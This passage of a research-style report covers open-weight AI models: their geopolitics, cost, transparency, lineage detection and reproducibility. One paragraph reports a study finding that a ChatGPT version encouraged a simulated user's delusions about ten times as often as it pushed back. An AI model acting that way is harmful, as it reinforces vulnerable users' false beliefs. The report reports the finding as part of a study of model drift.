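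In the United States, the Republican chairs of two House committees treat this dependence as a security problem. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models to the telecoms equipment that American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs argue that China is using cheap models from state-supported, loss-making companies to create lasting dependence, and that these companies have begun to charge. They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

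The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can run downloaded weights on its own servers, without any connection to the developer, and can replace them by changing software. The chairs themselves estimate that replacing derivatives can take months of work, whereas removing telecoms equipment took years. They argue more convincingly that derivatives are hard to find. People can rename a model, adapt it and build it into other products without having to disclose where it came from. The South Korean survey suggests that many companies would struggle to say which models they rely on.

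*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a list of components for AI products and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. An American programme would give developers another base model to choose from, but whoever pays for the base model would still decide what goes into it.

### The performance gap and the price

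Raschka's figure of about three months is in line with most other estimates. Hugging Face's Fall report gives a range of two to five months, according to 凤凰网. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimated a gap of about 4.4 months from the research organisation METR's data on how long a task models can complete.

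These estimates may be too favourable to open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would raise a model's score without making it more useful. All the estimates also cover only publicly available models, and companies may have stronger ones they haven't released.

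The gap also varies by subject. In one software engineering test in the Fall report, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 percent of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent. In a test of scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent, and most of the open-weight models scored below 10 percent. A group using an open-weight model would therefore give up little performance in programming but a lot in scientific research.

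The open GLM models are much cheaper to use than the proprietary Claude Fable 5, but the gap is much smaller per solved task than per token. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Fable 5 costs $50, about eleven times as much. But customers care about the cost of finishing the work. On the software engineering test, GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41. Dividing by the share of tasks each model solved gives about $5.80 and $19.20 per solved task, so Fable 5 was a little over three times as expensive.

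Fable 5 is also an expensive model to compare with. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the best-performing model on the market at each price. Open-weight models were the best choice at 41 percent of price points in June 2026, but at only 3 percent by the end of October. Village is a software company that uses its own index, and the percentages cover a range of possible budgets, not actual customer spending. The drop still suggests that proprietary developers have released cheaper models that compete directly with open-weight ones, so advocates of shared weights can't assume that they will always be the cheaper option.

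A company that avoids a model developer's fee may still pay other technology firms. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It had not paid a Chinese developer, but it runs the models on an American provider's infrastructure. In a case like this, sharing weights means that the money goes to the company that rents out the computers instead of the one that trained the model.

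Bommasani and colleagues worried that companies would neglect people who can't pay much. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a small model that runs on their phones, even without a signal. Projects like these support the claim about monetisation better than the price comparisons do, because no company offered the same thing at any price.

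### Why companies give weights away

A company that spends millions of dollars on a model usually expects to earn the money back somewhere else. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the reasoning in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), which Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) recommends as one of the clearest accounts. Meta earns its money from advertising and does not depend on selling access to models. Zuckerberg wanted Meta to avoid relying on a competitor's closed system, as it had with Apple's phones, and expected it to benefit if outside developers improved the tools around its models.

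Chip companies have a simpler reason to release free models, since each one gives people something to run on a chip. Nvidia and AMD each added more than 200 model repositories to Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organisation. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face considers many of these models to be demonstrations of the companies' hardware. Alibaba and Amazon, which also release weights, rent out cloud computing.

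Publishing weights can help a smaller developer such as Moonshot find users in countries where it is little known. But rivals can then host the same model and charge less, which may explain why Kimi K3's licence requires agreements with large hosting companies. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open-weight models depends more on economics than on technical ability, since developers need revenue to fund further investment. A developer that earns nothing from a base model may not build a successor.

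Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that openness may strengthen the largest companies. They accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but say this does little to spread power. The computing power, data and labour behind a large model remain with a few companies, as do the main programming tools, PyTorch (created by Meta) and TensorFlow (created by Google). When outsiders build on a company's model, they find its faults, write software for it and learn its methods, all of which the company can use for free. Companies can also describe themselves as open when they argue against regulation.

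A partial reply is that people who hold the weights control their own copies, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. This gives them real power, even if the base model came from a large company. A Māori broadcaster, for example, can benefit from adapting a speech model even if it couldn't train the original.

Another reply is that newcomers can still succeed at training base models. Meta, one of the main companies critics had in mind in 2023, lost its lead among open-weight developers within about two years. Moonshot, founded in 2023, made the best open-weight model of December 2026. This weakens the claim that openness protects the leading companies. But the newcomers are also well-funded companies, so their success does not show that a community of volunteers could do the same. The criticism is strong for base models and chips, but weaker for adaptation, where people have gained a good deal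 of control.

### Sharing the first training run

Some researchers want to share the expensive first step too, by training a base model on computers scattered across the internet. The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training on many chips, each chip calculates how its share of the data would change the weights, and the chips average their results before the next step. For a model with 10 billion weights stored as 32-bit numbers, each set of changes is 40 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than five minutes, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

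Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to communicate much less often in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each of k computers downloads the current weights, θ, and trains by itself for several hundred steps. This gives k different sets of weights, θ₁ to θₖ. The computers then share only the total change that each one made:

Δ = ((θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)) / k

θ(new) = θ − ηΔ

Here η controls how far the shared model moves. If η is 1, the result is the average of θ₁ to θₖ, the same calculation as a round of ColD Fusion. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the movement from previous rounds into the next. In an experiment that trained small language models on eight groups of chips, DiLoCo worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

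The startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights, in late 2024. Up to 14 machines on three continents trained the model at once. They exchanged changes to its weights once every 100 steps and rounded each number from 32 bits to 8, which reduced communication by a factor of 400. In 2026, the project behind *Covenant-72B* trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its participants sent only the largest changes, much as TIES keeps only the largest entries of a task vector, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded their contributions.

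A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight per token. This makes it possible to compare these runs with those of large companies:

| Model | Trained by | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Volunteers and companies over the internet | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Participants over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2, largest version (2023) | Meta | 8.4 × 10²³ |
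| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B used a little over half as much computing as Meta's largest model of 2023, and about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. The Grok 4 figure is an estimate by Epoch AI and includes training after the initial stage. The newest proprietary models have probably used more still. Better methods and data now let developers get more from the same amount of computing, so a model on this scale can be useful, but it is unlikely to compete with the best ones.

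INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, but not on home computers. Each machine had eight Nvidia H100s, chips that companies normally buy for data centres. Training this way lets several owners of expensive hardware train a model that none of them could train alone. The people who organise the run still choose the design and the data, and someone with a laptop can use the finished model but can't contribute much to it.

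### Chips and hosting

Sharing weights does not reduce the dependence on chip makers, and may increase demand for their products. In the Fall report, Hugging Face found that 41.6 percent of the leading models on its site had been trained on Nvidia hardware, up slightly from 40.8 percent in June. Developers did not disclose the hardware for about half of the leading models, so Nvidia's share among the rest was around 80 percent.

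The best open-weight models are also difficult to run. The largest one that Chinese developers released in the first seven months of 2026 has 2.78 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, the file takes up about 1,390 gigabytes, so holding it in memory requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. South Korea's plan to replace Chinese models has a similar problem. The government has supplied chips and data to local companies, whose models in the latest stage of the programme had between 250 billion and 750 billion weights. Kim points out that many small businesses can't afford to run models of that size, and wants the programme to produce smaller ones too. People with ordinary hardware can adapt small models freely, but most of them have to rent computers to adapt the largest ones.

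The files themselves depend heavily on one company, Hugging Face, which stores the models along with the tags, documentation and discussions that help people find and understand them. If it closed, raised its prices or removed a model, people could upload their own copies to another site, such as ModelScope, so hosting is easier to replace than a base model or a chip. The links between models and the record of who made what would be harder to rebuild, and some rarely downloaded models might disappear because nobody else had kept a copy. Relying on one hub also means relying on its security, and intruders got into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

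## Transparency: what a reused model tells its users

Anyone who downloads a model from a hub gets the weights and whatever the uploader chose to write about the model. With the weights, they can check how the model behaves without the developer's permission. But the weights reveal little about how it came to behave that way, and the documentation that could explain this tends to shrink as people reuse the model.

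### What the weights show and what they leave out

Suppose a hospital is considering a downloaded model that summarises patients' notes. Its staff can write thousands of pairs of notes that are identical except for the patient's sex, and count how often the summaries differ. They can record the network's internal activity to see which parts of a note affect the summary. If they know the base model, they can subtract its weights to see which layers fine-tuning changed most. They can repeat these tests as often as they like without the developer finding out what they tested.

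The staff can't tell from the weights whether the model trained on their own patients' records, or what the developer filtered out of the training data. Developers often pay people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that score well. The weights don't show who those people were, what instructions they followed, or the results of any tests that the developer ran before release and kept private. Many different datasets could produce a similar model, so there is no general way to work out the data from the weights.

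These gaps matter more when a model has many derivatives. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out that if a developer shares neither data nor code, its decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. For example, if a developer filtered out most of the Welsh text in its training data, thousands of derivatives would be poor at Welsh, and their makers might not know why.

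### What counts as open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and in October 2024 it released a separate definition for AI. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer has to provide three things:

- The weights.
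- The complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it.
- Enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The third requirement caused the most argument, because it does not oblige developers to release all of the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sets out different duties for different kinds of data:

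| Kind of training data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and share it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can look at it, for example on a website | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable: a third party provides it, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, medical records | Describe what it is, where it came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it |

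Critics think a model isn't truly open source unless all its training data is public. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports their concern that withholding data makes models harder to reproduce, inspect and secure. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Hospitals can't publish patients' records, and the law sometimes lets a developer train on a text but not redistribute it. Mozilla defended the compromise for similar reasons, while calling for more open datasets.

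The disagreement is partly about whether training data is the equivalent of source code. The Open Source Initiative argues that it isn't, because people who modify a model don't necessarily go back to its original data. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for the Initiative judged the training code and data-processing code more important for modifying a model. This argument is reasonable for modification, since nearly all the derivatives on Hugging Face came from people who never saw the base model's data. It is weaker for studying models, because a developer's description of the dataset isn't enough for an author to find out whether it includes their book, or for a researcher to check whether it includes a particular test question.

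None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's September 2026 report met even this compromise on data. The ten criteria Mozilla prints beside this result come from the older definition for software, which does not cover training data. The finding still stands, but a model could meet all ten criteria and fail the AI definition.

Some less prominent models do better. When volunteers checked models against a draft of the definition, Ai2's OLMo, Google's T5 and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The Open Source Initiative says the exercise was a test of the definition and does not certify any model.

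A model's licence label is a poor guide to its transparency. Users can learn from "Apache 2.0" on a model's page what they may do with the weights, but not what data the model was trained on. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but do not necessarily meet its definition of open source AI.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of open-weight and proprietary developers. It gives each of 13 companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information it made public about its main model. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the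 other six with help from an AI agent that searched for published information. Two people independently scored every item and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. These are some of the results, with the last four columns showing the percentage of points earned on each topic:

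| Developer | Weights | Total | How it got its data | What the data contains | Basic facts about the model | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 92 | 0 | 75 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 17 | 20 | 75 | 20 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 33 | 20 | 75 | 20 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 17 | 20 | 75 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Proprietary | 46 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 60 |
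| Amazon | Proprietary | 39 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| xAI | Proprietary | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight proprietary ones about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average only 30, and their models have far more derivatives. They do well on basic facts such as a model's size and design, which are hard to hide once the weights are public. Each earned one point out of five on the contents of its data, for stating how much it used, while Writer, which keeps its weights private, earned two.

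Wan and colleagues scored only companies, so the comparison leaves out some of the best-documented open models, including those from Ai2, a non-profit, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which universities lead. Companies that put more effort into dealing with the researchers also scored higher. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba submitted a report, but that can't fully explain their low scores, because Anthropic didn't submit one either.

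The average was 17 points higher in 2024, at 58, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items and kept only nine unchanged, often making the requirements stricter. Individual cases are clearer evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

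None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This is a particular problem for people who merge models, because they usually choose which ones to merge by test scores.

Records of what people download show a longer decline. The researchers behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* had trained annotators look up the training data of the most popular models. The table shows the percentage of downloads that went to models in each category:

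| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8 | 23.4 | 31.6 | 43.1 |
| No documented licence | 17.3 | 29.5 | 27.7 | 31.2 |

Part of this change comes from a shift in demand. Most early downloads were of small text models such as BERT. Users later moved towards large generative models, whose developers have more commercial and legal reasons not to disclose their training data. The figures show that a typical user in 2025 was much less likely to be able to look up what a model had trained on, but not that any particular developer became more secretive.

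### What gets lost from one model to the next

Every derivative inherits its base model's transparency gaps and can add more. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links on Hugging Face and found that they differed in about 48,000 cases (15 percent). If each link had the same independent chance of a licence change, 39 percent of models three steps from their base would have at least one change in their history.

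Most of the changes are from licences with commercial or other restrictions to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original terms, which prohibit certain uses. When a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those prohibitions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs developers' fear of legal action. Someone who downloads the model sees only the latest licence label and may not know that stricter terms apply.

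Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters, or 600 words. About 30 percent of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The phrase appears on cards for fine-tuned models and adapters but not for merges or quantised copies, so it probably comes from training software. Such software can record the training settings accurately, but not why someone chose the data or where the model tends to fail. A short card may be enough if it links to the parent's card, but only while the parent's page exists.

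An invented example shows how these losses add up. A company releases a base model under a licence that forbids medical use without the company's approval, and doesn't describe the training data. Three people fine-tune the model. A university researcher, who has the company's approval, trains it on medical questions and warns on the model card that it is unreliable on doses for children. A hobbyist trains it on Italian text and publishes it with an automatically generated card that doesn't name the dataset. A third person trains it to follow instructions, then deletes the model's page a few months later.

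Someone else merges the three models with TIES and labels the result MIT. The card names the three parents, but not their versions or the proportions. Another volunteer quantises the merge and links only to the merge's page. A nurse in Milan downloads the quantised copy and has some questions:

| What the nurse wants to know | Why it is hard to find out |
|---|---|
| What did the base model learn from? | The company never disclosed it. |
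| What Italian text did it learn from? | The hobbyist's card doesn't name the dataset. |
| Who wrote the examples of following instructions? | The page that might have answered this is gone. |
| Can it be trusted on children's doses? | The university's warning is two links away, and nobody repeated the test after the merge. |
| Are its test scores meaningful? | Nobody can check whether the training sets included the test questions. |
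| Is it legal to use at work? | The page shows MIT, while the base model's licence restricts medical use. |
| Which parent caused a particular mistake? | The card leaves out the versions and proportions. |

The first two answers were already missing before the merge. Later changes made the others harder to find, and some of that loss is easy to prevent. People who use mergekit, a common merging tool, list the parent models and their proportions in a configuration file, which they can publish with the model. Publishing the file wouldn't replace new tests, because the university's results are for a different model from the one the nurse is using.

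### Working out a model's parents from its weights

When nobody has recorded a model's parents, they can often be identified from its weights. Horwitz and colleagues mapped Hugging Face in the Model Atlas and found that more than 60 percent of models had no documented parent (cited in Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Some of those are base models, which have no parent, but many are probably derivatives.

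Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so two models with very similar weights are probably related. Similarity alone doesn't show which came first. MoTHer, an earlier method from Horwitz and colleagues, uses the distance between models' weights to determine which models to connect. It compares the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains, to determine which model in a pair came first. It then finds the family tree that best fits both measurements.

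Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares a sample of a model's weights with stored samples from 37 base models. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, always from the same positions. A similarity of 1 means that two samples point in exactly the same direction. A quantised copy of the language model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

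The tool was tested on 15 models from Hugging Face, with eight possible bases. It correctly identified the parent of all 13 models that had one among the eight, and matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs. The result is good, but the test was small. A tool that found only 80 percent of parents would still find all 13 about one time in 18.

The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merge. Most merging methods add up task vectors in some proportion, so the merged model's sample should be close to the same sum of its parents' samples. If y is the sample from the merge, x₀ the one from the base, and x₁, x₂ and so on the ones from possible parents, the tool looks for the proportions β that best fit

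y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

For one merge that used DARE and TIES, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the published ones. In the nurse's case, the tool could probably estimate how much of the model came from the medical and Italian models. It couldn't test for the deleted model unless someone had kept a copy, because it can only test parents it has samples for. It also has difficulty separating two parents with nearly identical task vectors.

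Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test what models know as well as their weights. Their idea is that a parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what it lost. To represent the lost part, they build a third model:

θ(difference) = θ₀ + θ(parent) − θ(child)

Here θ₀ is the set of weights from which the parent started its training. For language models, the method puts the same 300 questions to the parent, the child and the difference model, five times each, and turns the answers into lists of numbers. A small trained network combines the child's list with the difference model's. If the result is close enough to the parent's list, the method treats the parent and child as related.

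This method recognised 97 percent of true relationships among Llama 3.1 models and 99 percent among Qwen2.5 models. It wrongly linked 2 percent of unrelated Llama pairs and 1 percent of unrelated Qwen pairs. Those error rates are low for checking one suspected parent but high for searching a model hub, because even at 1 percent, comparing a model with a thousand unrelated ones would produce about ten false matches.

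The signal also fades over generations. For one family of image classifiers, similarity was typically about 0.85 between parent and child, 0.55 between grandparent and grandchild, and 0.42 one generation further. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. Removing a large share of the weights makes detection less reliable. So does distillation, because the new model doesn't inherit the old one's weights, and methods that compare only weights can't detect it at all. In a test with image classifiers, Shang and colleagues detected 76 percent of the better distilled copies but only 36 percent of the worst ones.

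Some relationships between models can be detected without their weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) infers them using only the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts, which some proprietary services also provide. Fine-tuning a model raises the probabilities it assigns to the training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it tend to keep the increase. If model B assigns higher probabilities to a set of legal texts than model A does, and the two are otherwise alike, B was probably fine-tuned from A.

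Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small family trees, most with seven models, and identified 74 percent of parents correctly. Random guessing would get about 17 percent in a tree of seven. To reach 74 percent, they needed examples from the training data. They also assumed they had every model in the tree and knew every fine-tuning task, and they left out merges.

All of these methods identify a model's relatives, which helps only if those relatives are well documented. Even with a perfect family tree, the nurse would need that documentation to learn what data the base model was trained on.

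### Checks that don't depend on the developer

Advocates of shared weights can reply that letting people inspect a model is also a form of transparency, alongside disclosure. Outsiders have to take much of a proprietary developer's report on trust, however long it is, and the developer can change a hosted model between inspections. People who download the weights have a fixed copy they can use to test the developer's claims themselves, including claims the developer would prefer nobody tested.

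People have already used open weights to check claims about models. In 2024, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, outsiders compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which its makers had promoted as a breakthrough, and found that the claims about it did not hold up. The same year, outsiders showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of another open-weight model.

A third case had a less clear outcome, even though the weights were available to compare. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it.

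These investigations also happened because skilled people chose to study a famous model. Nobody is likely to do the same for most models on Hugging Face, so a typical derivative can be inspected but probably isn't. Inspection also can't replace disclosure on some subjects, such as what the developer tested before release. Anthropic publishes more about its models' risks than DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba do, so users may learn more about that testing for Claude than for Qwen.

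A developer can release a model's weights and also document its training data. IBM releases the weights of its Granite models, and it was the only company in the Transparency Index that described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and gave outside auditors access to the data. Someone who fine-tunes Granite therefore starts with a much fuller record than someone who fine-tunes Qwen, although they still decide whether to pass it on.

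## Reproducibility: rerunning, rebuilding and retraining

Even when a developer documents well how a model was made, others may not be able to repeat the work. Researchers use "reproducible" for at least three tests. They may run the same model again and check that it gives the same output. They may rebuild a derivative, such as a merge, from its parents. Or they may retrain the base model from its original data to see whether the method gives a similar result.

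| Release | Rerun the model | Rebuild a derivative | Retrain the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Only while the provider offers that version | Only through the provider's own fine-tuning service, if it has one | No |
| Open-weight | Yes, as long as someone keeps a copy | Yes for a merge, given the parents and the recipe. A fine-tuned model also needs its training data and code | No |
| Fully open | Yes | The same as for open-weight models | Yes, for those who can afford it |

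### Models that change or disappear

The best-known early evidence about proprietary models comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The March version worked through the problem in steps, as the prompt requested, and wrote 638 characters on average. The June version wrote about four characters and called nearly every number composite, which scored about 50 percent because half the numbers were composite. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to work in steps, not that it had become worse at arithmetic. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

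On a second mathematical task, 67.6 percent of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions twice, only 2.8 and 7.0 percent of its answers changed.

OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, so a researcher who had specified the March version could still use it in June. Names without a date are riskier. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using a name that always points to the latest chat version of GPT-5. In another team's benchmark run from August 2025, harmful behaviour such as encouraging the delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October, helpful behaviour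 was more common by a similar margin. An older model, GPT-4o, behaved about the same in both months, so differences between the two teams' methods probably don't explain the reversal.

A provider can also change a service without touching the weights, for example by adding a safety filter or rewriting the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. *Silent Updates* (2026) calls any such change a silent update if it noticeably affects users and is not disclosed. In October 2025, xAI's Grok 4 gave a pseudo-scientific text scores between 10 and 92 on its website. Two weeks later the scores were all between 70 and 75, according to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), although xAI had documented no new version. Scores from the API, which programmers use to connect software to the model, stayed the same.

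Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, looked for such changes by asking five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026. Three services changed in that time:

- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data, and its comments were 16 percent longer.
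- Mistral's chatbot became much less confident after the company moved accounts to a new interface.
- On five days, Claude Opus 5 was far more likely to rate a policy as having no effect, and nothing in the interface or in its account of itself had changed.

The chatbots' overall conclusions stayed mostly the same, and for most of the chatbots, waiting 25 days made less difference than switching to another company's model. But a study that depended on exact scores could have produced wrong results without the researcher noticing.

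Retirement is a simpler problem, because the model becomes unavailable. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three months for specialised versions. It will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after releasing it. In October it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model, even if the customers want to keep them.

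Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. The company has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point.

These retirements affect a lot of research. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Since 2023, nearly half had used a proprietary model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of all the papers that used one, 71.6 percent relied on at least one version that its provider had retired or scheduled for retirement by June 2026, and 34.3 percent on at least one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every proprietary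 model used had been shut down. Only 14 percent of mentions gave an exact version, so it is often unclear which model a result came from.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found that 42 percent of model mentions in biomedical papers involved a model that was retired by the time of publication or due to retire within two years of it. That figure is already too low, because they treated GPT-4o, which 1,302 papers had used, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since set one for January 2027. They also used a version of GPT-4o to extract the model names from the papers, so other researchers may soon be unable to repeat that step.

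Hosted services withdraw open-weight models too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in one experiment disappeared from a provider's service within about three months, including models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, which usually publish their weights. When a service drops an open-weight model, a researcher can download the weights or find another host.

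Open weights solve only part of the reproducibility problem. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Thirteen had incomplete or unusable code or data, which an open model would not have fixed. Of the other five, two seemed partly reproducible and three did not seem reproducible at all. An open-weight model also cannot replace GPT-5 in a study of GPT-5's behavior.

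### Why the same weights can give different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero.

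The differences come from rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. It may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ gets rounded to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip divides up its sums. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls how the software picks tokens, not the arithmetic.

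Most of these errors are too small to matter, but some can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the most probable next word in one run was "know", at 49.75 percent, with "have" at 43.91 percent. In another run, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. Once two answers differ by a word, everything after that word can differ too. Models that write long chains of reasoning are especially vulnerable because they have more chances to diverge.

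Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy on two mathematics tests across the 12 set-ups. Only the first two models write out long reasoning.

| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
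|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points is a difference of nearly three questions. That is enough to make one model look better than another when the only real difference is the hardware. Calculating with 32-bit numbers almost eliminates the variation, but it takes more memory and time. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues built a tool that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits only for the calculations.

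Another fix is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When He's team did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, this can slow the server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that the speed of a server handling 11 requests fell by 56 percent if even one of them needed a repeatable answer. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shape of the calculation constant by padding batches, and was 15 to 324 percent faster than the earlier fix. Answers can also vary for reasons other than batch size. *Vosti* (2026) found that the repeatable modes of two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang, still gave mismatched results when the server split up a long prompt differently or reused earlier work.

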